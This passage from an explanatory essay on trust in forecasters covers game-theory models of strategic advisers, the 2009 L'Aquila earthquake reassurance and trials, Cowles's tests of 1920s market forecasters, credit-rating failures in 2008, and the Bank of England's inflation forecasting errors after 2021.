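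An opposed adviser would act differently with a more suspicious client. If she began with only a 30% belief that her adviser was honest, and nine true answers taught her nothing, she would ignore his last answer. An opposed adviser would then gain nothing by saving his lie for the last answer, so he would sometimes lie early to gain at least a little. A client whose adviser had not yet lied could therefore reasonably trust him more than before.

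How sharply the stakes rise also affects when an opposed adviser lies. If he tells the truth on the question before a larger one, he loses the present stake but can win the larger one by lying later. Lying now would win him only the present stake. So he gains by waiting only if the later stake is more than twice the present one. If each stake is at most double the one before, he does best to lie at once, and the client loses only the first, smallest stake. A client who can choose the stakes can therefore test an adviser by raising them gradually. At a critical moment she usually can't, because events set the stakes.

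Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this in the laboratory. Some participants sent messages about a fact that others had to guess. Some senders always told the truth, and the rest gained when the receivers guessed wrong. Receivers learned after each of five rounds whether the message had been true, and the last round counted for much more than the others. About 25% of the time, the senders who gained from wrong guesses told the truth until the last round and then lied. This tactic earned more than any other observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no extra caution in the last round. Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results by supposing that about three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely, relying on broad averages over the whole game.

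### Honest mistakes as cover, and short records

In Sobel's example a single lie ends the adviser's career, because honest advisers never make mistakes. In practice, even honest advisers make mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders or financial gurus, and found that a dishonest adviser can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully exposed.

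Suppose an honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time. A dishonest adviser has equally good information but gives the opposite of the tip he believes a quarter of the time, so he is right 65% of the time. Each wrong tip multiplies the odds that an adviser is honest by 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 0.57, and each right one multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.65, or 1.23. A client who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, then sees seven right tips and three wrong ones, still puts the chance at 44%. After a hundred tips with 35 wrong, the chance is below 1%. But a dishonest adviser who notices that he is losing the client's trust can tell the truth for a while and regain some of it.

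Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, found a similar pattern among people who played experts advising investors. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, but others were deniable. When experts had a reputation to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones.

Short records also let a dishonest adviser regain trust and lie again. Suppose each new client can see only the adviser's last three answers. If he lies to one client, the next three can see the lie. They can still deal with him fairly safely, because he gains more by cleaning up his record than by cheating them while they expect it. After he gives those three clients true answers, the next client sees a clean record and trusts him fully, so he lies again.

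In what game theorists call a reputation bubble, trust in an adviser grows step by step and then collapses, although the adviser never changes. Clients who know his history benefit from the growing trust at the expense of those who arrive later. Full records would prevent such bubbles, which is one reason to be wary of a predictor that advertises only its recent successes.

### Telling the three apart

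The three explanations predict different things about a real collapse, and some of the signs are easy to look for.

| Sign | Bad news weighs more | Cascade | Strategic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | Most followers privately trust the predictor | Many followers have private doubts | The record on small questions is clean |
| Trigger | A serious or hidden failure | A minor finding, or a rumour of change | A false statement when the stakes are highest |
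| Who gains from the error | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | The adviser |
| Who leaves first | The undecided and those already suspicious | The private doubters, then people who see them leave | Anyone who learns of the lie |

When nobody measured private trust, the size of the trigger is the most useful clue to why followers left. If a small finding drives away nearly all of a predictor's followers, either they were already unsure or the finding was more serious than it looked. Comparing people who could see others leaving with people who only heard the news also helps. The first group should leave at a higher rate in a cascade, while both groups should leave at about the same rate if the news itself caused the departures.

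Telling a lie from an honest error usually takes evidence about what the adviser believed at the time, such as letters or internal reports. The direction of the error is weaker evidence, because honest predictors can also err in the same direction several times in a row, as pollsters probably did in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024.

These signs rule out some explanations for the Literary Digest. Its error in 1936 was nearly 20 points, too large to count as a minor finding, and its editors lost their magazine by being wrong, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. The remaining explanations are bad news and the presence of rival pollsters who had picked the winner. The 50 political writers who all predicted in 1948 that Dewey would win look more like a cascade, but the polls that favoured Dewey were public, so the writers could also have reached the same conclusion separately.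 Telling the two apart would have required asking each writer before the election what they had heard directly from voters, and whether they would have written the same thing without seeing the polls.

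## L'Aquila, 2009: reassurance before an earthquake

On 31 March 2009 an official told the people of L'Aquila, a mountain city in central Italy, that the tremors of the past few months posed no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. This case of over-trust at a critical moment is unusually well documented because a wiretap recorded the official's superior explaining what he wanted the public to hear.

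### The tremors and the radon predictions

Earthquakes had largely destroyed L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began in October 2008 and became more frequent. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives a prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Seismologists call a cluster like this, with no dominant shock, a swarm.

Local people had a custom of going outside when the ground shook. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told Hall that whenever this happened at night, his father took the family out. The children slept in the car, and the fathers stood in a nearby square smoking until morning.

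Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, made people more anxious with his earthquake predictions. He had built detectors for radon, a gas that seeps out of rock, and believed that its level changed in the day before an earthquake. Nobody has shown that this method works. After the disaster the Italian government appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, ten scientists from nine countries, to review the field. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), concluded that at least two of Giuliani's predictions were false alarms. It found no evidence that Giuliani, whom The Guardian called "The Man Who Predicted An Earthquake", had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

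On the morning of 30 March the regional civil-protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, then telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for the office. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the call from the court papers. Bertolaso told Stati that her staff must never say there would be no more earthquakes. He then said he was sending Italy's best seismologists to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people". They would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because the tremors released energy and so "the big one" would never come.

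Before the experts met, Bertolaso had decided what they would conclude. But he seems to have believed the claim about energy, and he had nothing to gain from an earthquake that proved him wrong. So he was unlike the dishonest adviser in Sobel's model, who knows the truth and hides it.

### The meeting and the interview

The experts belonged to or advised the Major Risks Commission, a panel that assesses natural hazards for the government. They met in L'Aquila for an hour on the evening of 31 March, with about a dozen local officials present. Someone asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like the one in 1703. Enzo Boschi, president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), answered that this was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out.

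According to the international commission's English version, Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said there was no reason to call a run of small tremors a "sure precursor" of a strong one. That is correct, because most swarms end without a large earthquake. A version published by the Geological Society in London in 2010 leaves out "sure", which makes the statement wrong, because a swarm does raise the chance of a large earthquake.

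Barberi also told the officials that a large earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings. But the experts hardly discussed what residents should do if the ground shook again that week. Stati thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

Television viewers mostly saw an interview that Bernardo De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer and Bertolaso's deputy, had given before the meeting. He said there was no danger and that scientists had assured him the situation was favourable because of a "continuous discharge of energy". When the reporter suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. Two of the scientists, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the discharge idea.

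The public message closely matched what Bertolaso had said on the telephone the day before, and the experts' visit gave it authority. The message came before the meeting began, so it was not a garbled report of the discussion.

### What scientists could and could not know

The discharge idea is wrong because small tremors release too little energy. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3, like the one that struck L'Aquila, releases as much as about 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4. Bertolaso's hundred tremors would have released less than 4% of that energy. Tremors also shift stress onto nearby rock, which can set off further earthquakes.

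A swarm therefore raises the chance of a large earthquake, though the chance stays low. The seismologist Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, estimated in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that the swarm had raised the probability perhaps a hundredfold above its long-term average. If a large earthquake strikes L'Aquila about once in 250 years, roughly the gap between those of 1461 and 1703, the chance on an ordinary day is about 1 in 91,000, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 1 in 900.

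A 1988 study by the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues gives a somewhat higher figure. They examined past swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that a large earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2% of the time. By either estimate, an alarm would almost certainly have been false, and reassurance would nearly always have seemed right. At the 2% rate, an official who told people to relax after every such shock would have been correct about 49 times in 50, but residents could not have told from his record when he would be wrong.

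A 2% risk did not justify emptying the city. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) compares the costs and benefits and finds that evacuation is rarely worthwhile, but that precautions should concentrate on the weakest buildings and the poorest soil. Death rates in the earthquake show why. *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* (Alexander and Magni, 2013) counts 202 deaths in the city, which had about 64,000 people, and 39 in the village of Onna, which had about 310 and stood on soft ground that amplified the shaking. If the chance of a large earthquake on a given night was 1%, the average risk of dying in it was about 1 in 32,000 for city residents and about 1 in 800 for villagers in Onna. The risk was higher for people who stayed indoors, because these averages include people who had gone out.

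Spending a night in the car is much less disruptive than evacuating a city. A precaution can be sensible even if it is nearly always unnecessary, as with the family that shelters from tornadoes. The old custom was probably sensible for people in fragile houses.

### How "unlikely" became "safe"

Several different claims were circulating in L'Aquila by the end of 31 March:

| Claim | Where it came from | Accuracy |
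|---|---|---|
| A large earthquake soon is unlikely but possible | Boschi, at the meeting | Correct |
| Small tremors are not a sure sign of a large one | Barberi, in the commission's translation | Correct but incomplete |
| There is no danger, because the tremors discharge energy | De Bernardinis, on television | Wrong |
| The more tremors, the less danger | Residents, according to a lawyer for victims' families | Wrong |

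A family could accept the first two claims and still see a reason to sleep outdoors, but not the last two. Jordan and his colleagues use the term "anti-alarm" for a flat statement that no earthquake will happen. Jordan thinks the authorities ended up making one because Giuliani had drawn them into arguing over a yes-or-no question, whether a large earthquake was coming. In refuting his "yes", they seemed to answer "no", although no scientist could justify either answer.

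The experts also limited themselves to prediction, although residents needed advice as well. The only practical advice that viewers remembered was to have a glass of wine. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Hall that people know nobody can predict earthquakes and "just want clear advice on what they should do".

### Did the reassurance keep people indoors?

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. Vittorini, his wife and their nine-year-old daughter debated whether to go outside. He remembered the assurances and persuaded them to stay. The main earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m., and their apartment building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter.

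Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, told prosecutors a similar story. After the shock of 30 March his family had taken refuge in the grounds of the city's castle. On 5 April they talked it over, recalled what officials had said, and stayed at home, "changing our usual habit". His wife and two daughters died in the earthquake.

These accounts are stronger evidence than a general complaint about officials because each compares how the same family behaved before and after the reassurance. Vittorini too had urged his wife to leave the house on 30 March. But the earlier shock was also slightly stronger and came in the afternoon, when going out was easier. Months of harmless tremors could also have made people less cautious, even without the televised reassurance. The witnesses were describing their reasoning after a terrible loss, which makes it easy to give one remembered sentence too much weight.

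Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that the judge in the experts' trial asked relatives and friends how each victim had behaved in earlier tremors, whether the victim had heard the outcome of the meeting, and what the victim did afterwards. He excluded victims who had stayed in for other reasons. He also excluded those whom a better warning would not have saved, such as an elderly woman who always slept near the door during tremors but whose roof fell too fast for her to get out.

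According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the charges covered 29 deaths, about 9% of the total. That figure reflects the cases prosecutors thought they could prove, so it is a poor estimate of how many people died because of the reassurance. Alexander and Magni, who also interviewed 250 survivors, offer fatalism as another reason people stayed indoors. They found women tended to be more fatalistic than men and less likely to leave home between the evening shock and the main one. Fatalism may explain many of the deaths, but it doesn't easily explain why a family that went out on 30 March stayed in on 5 April.

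The reassurance therefore probably changed what some families did, though it is unknown how many. Vittorini's impression was that the old people went outside that night, while those used to "the Internet, television, science" stayed in. If he was right, the people who followed official information most closely were in the most danger.

### The trials

In June 2010 prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter that treated the case as a prosecution for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, denied this, telling Hall, "I know they can't predict earthquakes." He argued that the law required the commission to assess risk, which depends on buildings as well as tremors, and that it had barely mentioned the buildings. Barberi himself had led a 1999 survey that found more than 550 masonry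 buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake.

The scientists replied that their statements had been correct. Boschi pointed to his institute's hazard map, which marked the region as one of the most dangerous in Italy, and said he had not known about the press conference held after the meeting. De Bernardinis's lawyer said his client had only repeated what scientists told him, but several of the scientists noted that he had spoken before they met. Barberi's lawyer compared the advice to telling a traveller to fly because flying is safer than driving, which remains good advice even if the plane crashes. That comparison holds only if the advice reflects the current risk, which the swarm had changed.

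On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He called their analysis "superficial, approximate and generic". According to Scotti, Billi reasoned that if nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can predict that there won't be one.

An appeal court cleared the six scientists on 10 November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the judges agreed that official reassurance had caused some of the deaths, but they blamed De Bernardinis alone. They held that the scientists' duty was to follow the science of the time, and that in 2009 there was no reason to think the swarm had increased the risk.

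This last finding looks wrong. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist then on the Major Risks Commission, called it "scientifically false" to say that a cluster doesn't change the probability of a large earthquake, and Grandori's study had appeared 21 years before the disaster. The scientists had a better defence because the Civil Protection Department, not its advisers, was responsible for what the public heard.

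The prosecutors appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court. There, prosecutor Romolo Como asked why none of the experts at the meeting had stood up to call the discharge idea nonsense (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). The appeal judges had found that the experts never discussed the idea, and the official minutes don't mention it. Another prosecutor, Giuseppina Fodaroni, told the court that the experts' message had been neutral and should have made De Bernardinis more careful. On 20 November 2015 the court upheld the appeal verdict in full. A separate court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

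Imperiale and Vanclay judge the scientists more harshly than the final ruling did. They report that Barberi and another expert, Mauro Dolce, each telephoned Bertolaso after the meeting to say that it "went as instructed", and conclude that the meeting was a political stunt. The calls are good evidence that both men knew what Bertolaso wanted, but they don't show that either said anything he believed to be false. Boschi maintained that the scientists realised only later that the meeting's purpose was to calm people.

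### Trust and forecasting since

The evidence on public trust comes mostly from what residents said. Vittorini told Hall that he felt "betrayed by science". Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that when the appeal court announced its verdict, people outside shouted "shame" and said the state had acquitted itself. These reactions suggest that many residents doubted officials' good faith as well as their accuracy. However, people whose relatives died are not typical of Italians, and L'Aquila's residents had other reasons for anger, including badly constructed buildings.

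Scientists became more cautious about speaking. Boschi said in 2011 that he used to answer journalists' questions but had stopped, because "Scientists have to shut up." Members of the Major Risks Commission resigned in protest at the 2012 convictions but returned within days to deal with another earthquake swarm in southern Italy. In *The L'Aquila trial*, Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues describe a "tremendous impact" on how scientists give expert opinions.

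Italian officials already knew that warning people could get them into legal trouble. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, evacuated several Tuscan villages after a swarm. No large earthquake came, and he was investigated for causing panic. FitzRoy had worried about false alarms, but after 2012 an Italian official had reason to fear both a false alarm and a missed earthquake. Saying nothing might look safest, but it would leave people to rely on someone like Giuliani.

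Jordan's commission instead recommended what it called operational earthquake forecasting. Scientists would publish the probability of a large earthquake at regular intervals, in quiet periods as well as in crises, and test their forecasts against what happened. Officials would decide in advance which probability should trigger which action. This would separate the predictor's job from the adviser's, and the routine forecasts would teach people what probabilities are normal. People would need that baseline because "a hundred times the usual risk" and "a chance of 1 in 900" can describe the same day in L'Aquila, and either phrase could mislead without the other.

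INGV began testing 24-hour aftershock forecasts on 7 April 2009, the day after the earthquake, and later checks showed that they tracked the aftershocks well. Forecasting is easiest after a large earthquake, because aftershocks are frequent, and it helps officials less before one. In *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016) found that evacuating the centre of a city before a magnitude 6.6 earthquake would be justified if a shock of at least 5.5 came first, but the strongest shock before the L'Aquila earthquake was 4.1.

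*Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024) reviews the forecasting systems that several countries now run. The US Geological Survey publishes aftershock probabilities after larger earthquakes. INGV built a system for Italy but at first sent the forecasts to the Civil Protection Department and not to the public.

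## Financial forecasters and rating agencies from 1929 to today

Investors who doubted the credit-rating agencies after 2008 often had to keep using them because laws and contracts required the agencies' ratings. People in L'Aquila who doubted the official reassurance, by contrast, could sleep in their cars. After the crash of 1929, people kept relying on forecasters they no longer trusted, even though nobody had to buy a forecast. After 2021, Britons unhappy with the Bank of England still had to live with the interest rates it set.

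### Three forecasters and one crash

By the 1920s American businesses could subscribe to weekly economic forecasts. Roger Babson, who ran one of the largest services, believed that booms and slumps followed Newton's law of action and reaction. On 5 September 1929 he told a business conference, "Sooner or later a crash is coming, and it may be terrific." The Dow Jones index of share prices had peaked at 381 two days earlier, and by July 1932 it had fallen to 41.

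Babson had given the same warning in September 1927 and September 1928, and the Dow nearly doubled between the first warning and the peak. Since he named no date, rising prices could not prove him wrong, and clients could not tell when to sell. The crash still made him famous. His company survived the Depression, and in 1940 he ran for president as the Prohibition Party candidate.

Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who also sold a weekly index of prices, said in mid-October 1929 that shares had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". He believed it, and had borrowed heavily to buy shares. He lost roughly $10 million, and Yale bought his house so he could keep living there. In 1933 he published a theory of how debt and falling prices deepen a depression. Few economists paid attention at the time, but many now consider it among his best work.

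The Harvard Economic Service had the most systematic method. Its staff plotted separate curves for speculation, business activity and the money market, and had found that between 1903 and 1914 the curves usually turned in that order. By that rule, the collapse in share prices in October 1929 pointed to a fall in business. In November, however, the service wrote in its letter that a serious depression was "outside the range of probability", and it went on expecting a recovery through 1930. Harvard closed the service at the end of 1931.

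These forecasters may have had no way to foresee the Depression. In 1988 the economists Kathryn Dominguez, Ray Fair and Matthew Shapiro applied modern statistical methods to the data that Harvard and Yale had used, and those methods didn't predict the Depression either. If so, the forecasters' mistake was overconfidence, since an honest forecast would have given a wide range of outcomes.

### Cowles's test

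Alfred Cowles, a wealthy investor who subscribed to several market services, began recording their advice in 1928 to find out which was best. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1932) reported on 45 organisations, and *Econometrica* published it the next year.

| Who | What they tried to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 financial services | Pick shares, in about 7,500 recommendations | 1.43% a year worse than the average share |
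| 20 fire insurance companies | Pick shares for their own funds | 1.20% a year worse than the average share |
| 24 financial publications | Predict the whole market | 4% a year worse than random forecasts |

Some of the services did well, so Cowles tested whether luck could explain the best records. He drew cards to create imaginary forecasters who guessed at random, and found that the best real forecasters had done little or no better than the luckiest imaginary ones. If a guesser has a one-in-twenty chance of achieving an impressive record, the chance that at least one of 24 guessers achieves one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A customer who picks last year's best service will therefore usually find one that looks skilled, even if they are all guessing.

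Cowles also tested William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the Wall Street Journal, who had predicted the market's direction for 26 years. Half of his 90 changes of view were right. According to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, following him would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% for holding the Dow's shares. A later re-analysis, *The Dow Theory*, reached the opposite conclusion about Hamilton, because his followers would often have been out of the market and their returns were good for the lower risk they took. This disagreement doesn't affect Cowles's findings on the 24 publications.

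In a 1944 follow-up, Cowles found that more than half of the 24 publications had closed. The other 11 had records of 10 to 15 years and showed no ability to predict the market. Investors kept buying forecasts anyway. Many years later, Cowles told an interviewer that more negative studies would make no difference, because customers "want to believe that somebody really knows".

His evidence also suggests some less psychological reasons. Customers could drop a failed service and try another, as astrologers' clients did, so particular services closed without discrediting forecasting itself. Stockopedia, an investors' website, quotes Cowles's complaint that many forecasts were worded so loosely that the forecaster could defend them afterwards. Many customers also needed some view of the future. A manufacturer ordering next year's steel has to assume something about next year's sales, and Cowles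 had shown only that the services couldn't predict share prices.

### How a mortgage bond became triple-A

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, from triple-A down to D. To rate a company, analysts study its accounts and prospects, and a committee votes on the grade. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Around 1970, the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share the publications for free.

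Rating agencies needed a different procedure for mortgage bonds. A bank put several thousand home loans into a pool and sold the right to the repayments in slices. If borrowers defaulted, the bottom slice lost money first, and the top slice lost money only after all the slices below it were wiped out. The agency used a model to estimate the losses, then calculated how large the lower slices had to be for the top one to earn a triple-A rating. Typically, 80% to 95% of a pool of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, received a triple-A rating.

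The lower slices were hard to sell, so banks pooled them and sliced the pool again, which produced more triple-A bonds. Bonds from this second pool were called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The agency Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash.

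The Commission's 2011 final report says that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report, says that Moody's and its rival S&P cut the vast majority of their triple-A mortgage ratings to junk, meaning speculative grade.

A downgrade is a revised prediction, and the eventual losses were smaller than these figures suggest. In 2018 the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that triple-A mortgage securities had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013. That is bad for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no losses, but the securities were far from worthless. CDOs did much worse, and investors who had to sell either kind of security in 2008 got very low prices.

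### Why so many ratings failed together

The agencies' models gave little weight to a fall in house prices across the whole country. Suppose a CDO holds 100 slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its triple-A part is safe unless more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall everywhere, and that each slice has a 41% chance of failing if they do and a 1% chance if they don't. The overall chance for each slice is still 5%, so a model could estimate that correctly and still greatly understate the risk to the triple-A part, which now loses money about one time in ten.

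American house prices had hardly ever fallen nationwide since the Second World War, so little in recent history suggested that they would fall by more than a quarter after 2006. The Commission also found that Moody's had no model designed for subprime securities until late 2006, when it had already rated nearly 19,000 of them. A model fitted to good years, like a forecaster who has faced only ordinary days, is untested in a crisis.

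The third reason was the fee, since a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. The Senate report states that accurate ratings of risky mortgage securities would have slowed the market and cut the agencies' profits, and that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew the risks were rising. Unlike the dishonest adviser in Sobel's model, the agencies gained nothing from investors' losses, but their fee gave them a reason to lean towards optimistic ratings on every deal.

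It is hard to say how much the fees that bond issuers paid rating agencies influenced the ratings. Banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch also kept large amounts of mortgage-backed bonds and lost heavily on them, which suggests that many people in the industry believed the ratings. But a favorable rating is weak evidence when the issuer has paid for it, and investors knew that issuers paid.

### Rules that required ratings

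American regulators began writing credit ratings into their rules long before mortgage bonds existed. In 1936, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, the regulator of national banks barred those banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, the line between safer bonds and junk. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, started using ratings in its own rules and accepted them only from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. These rules made the three agencies' ratings useful even to people who had little confidence in them.

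Later rules rewarded banks for holding highly rated bonds. From 2002, an American bank had to fund $100 of ordinary home loans with at least $4 of its owners' money, but needed only $1.60 for $100 of triple-A mortgage bonds. A banker who privately doubted the bonds still gained from the lower requirement.

The same rules made the fall steeper. The Senate report states that investors had to sell bonds that lost their investment grade when the agencies downgraded hundreds of subprime securities over a few days in July 2007, and when S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,000 securities and CDOs on one day in January 2008. A fund could be forced to sell even if its managers disagreed with the new rating. From outside, these sales would look much like a cascade, though the sellers were obeying a rule and needn't have learned anything from one another.

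### The agencies after the crash

Investors who had a choice left the product that failed. Sales of new mortgage bonds without a government guarantee, which had exceeded $1 trillion a year, almost stopped after 2008. But the agencies kept their customers in other markets. According to Carrier Management, the three large agencies issued 98.8% of all ratings at the end of 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012. Moody's revenue fell 22% in 2008 but passed its 2007 level in 2011. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

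Congress tried to reduce reliance on credit ratings in 2010 by ordering federal agencies to remove them from their rules. The same law made it easier to sue rating agencies over ratings printed in the sales documents for new bonds, so the rating agencies refused to let anyone print them. SEC rules required a rating in the documents for many bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds were about to stop. The SEC waived its requirement within days and later extended the waiver indefinitely.

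A year later S&P cut the US government's rating from triple-A. That evening, regulators told banks that the capital rules would treat government bonds as before. Investors bought more of the bonds, and yields fell. They could judge the US government for themselves, and in this case no rule forced them to sell.

Ratings now have a smaller legal role in the United States, but state regulators still use them to decide how much capital insurers need. Many other countries also use them in bank rules. The SEC registers and inspects the agencies, and its staff reports the findings each year (SEC, 2025).

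The big three still account for more than nine in ten outstanding ratings, most of them on government bonds, but new deals are more open to competition. *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Kroll, a smaller agency, rated the most mortgage securities in 2025. Many investors have not updated their own contracts to match the law, though. An opinion article in Open Banker points out that CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only the big three in several of its investment programmes.

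### "Transitory" inflation, 2021 to 2023

Central banks forecast inflation because changes in interest rates take a year or more to affect prices. When prices began to rise quickly in 2021, as economies reopened after the pandemic, most central banks expected the high inflation to be temporary. In June 2021 the typical policymaker at the US Federal Reserve expected inflation of 2.1% in 2022, but it came to nearly 6%. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* attributes the Bank's similar mistake to overconfidence that businesses and households would keep expecting low inflation.

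British inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The forecasts assume that energy prices and interest rates will follow the paths financial markets expect, so they are usually wrong when one of those assumptions is wrong.

For the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff put the energy prices that actually occurred into the 2021 models and found that these explained about half of the error in the inflation forecasts. Other global factors, such as blocked supply chains, explained most of the rest. These factors did not explain why inflation then stayed high, and the Bank's later forecasts were repeatedly too low.

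None of the alternatives the Bank's staff tried, including simple statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, would have beaten the Bank's own forecasts over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a separate evaluation, also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by the usual benchmarks. Some individuals did better, but nobody could have known beforehand to trust them over their colleagues. In June 2021 Andy Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, predicted inflation nearer 4% than 3% by the end of the year, and it reached 5.4%. The public also underestimated inflation. In August 2021 the median person in the Bank's survey expected prices to rise 2.7% over the next year, and they rose 9.9%.

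### What the public thought

That quarterly survey also asks people whether they are satisfied with how the Bank sets interest rates to control inflation. Net satisfaction is the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied.

| Survey | Net satisfaction | Inflation that month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | +24 | 2.1% |
| August 2021 | +18 | 3.2% |
| November 2022 | −12 | 10.7% |
| May 2023 | −13 | 8.7% |
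| August 2023 | −21 | 6.7% |
| May 2024 | −4 | 2.0% |

The Bank of England (2021) reported net public satisfaction of +25 in February 2021, before inflation rose, but warned that a switch to online interviews in 2020 makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones. Satisfaction was lowest in August 2023, when 19% were satisfied and 40% dissatisfied (Gulliver-Needham, *Public satisfaction with Bank of England falls to record low*). Researchers at NIESR, a London economic institute, found this surprising because inflation had been falling for months and people seemed to know it.

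One likely reason is that falling inflation still means rising prices, and that by August 2023 the Bank had raised its main interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25%, which pushed up mortgage payments. If so, people were reacting to the rate rises as well as to the forecasting error. Inflation was almost the same in May 2021 and May 2024, but satisfaction differed by 28 points, which fits this explanation. Because the survey covers interest rates but not forecasts, it can't separate lost trust in the Bank's predictions from anger about the cost of living.

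The recovery has been slow. Bank of England (2026) reports net satisfaction of +2 in February 2026 and −2 in May. Respondents could not opt out of the Bank's decisions, since a borrower whose mortgage follows Bank Rate pays it whatever they think of the Bank.

### The Bernanke review and what changed

In 2023 the Bank of England's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the bank's forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared its forecasts with those of six other central banks and found that all had become less accurate by similar amounts. He concluded that large errors were probably inevitable, and that any faults in method were common to central banks.

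He was harsher about the Bank's forecasting tools. Some software was out of date, the main economic model had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift repairs had made the system too unwieldy for some useful work. Staff also built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which could hide changes in the economy. He made twelve recommendations, including that the Bank explain its large errors, publish scenarios showing what would happen under different assumptions, and drop its fan charts, which show a widening band of possible outcomes around the forecast.

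The Bank has followed much of this advice. It first published its evaluation of past forecasts in January 2026, and *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes. Since November 2025, each member of the committee that sets interest rates has been able to explain their own view in the minutes. The central forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but now a majority need only agree that it is a reasonable baseline. The Bank has kept the fan charts for now, but it bases them on past errors and describes the balance of risks in words.

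In April 2026, as war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of its Monetary Policy Committee, objected to making this a habit. In *Central reservations* (2026), he argued that scenarios don't show which outcome is most likely, and he defended the fan chart because it shows how uncertain a forecast is. He blamed recent errors partly on the assumption that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, which has been a poor predictor for twenty years.

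Taylor and Bernanke agree that people trust a single line on a chart too much, but they disagree about the remedy. Scenarios are hard to score because a forecaster who publishes three paths without probabilities can't easily be wrong, which was Cowles's complaint about the market letters. The public can check a central forecast published with a range that reflects its uncertainty.

### Who could leave

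| | Market forecasters after 1929 | Rating agencies after 2008 | Bank of England after 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the errors | Anyone could see a wrong forecast, but it took Cowles's records to show a lack of skill | Almost nobody until borrowers defaulted, then everyone | Everyone, each month |
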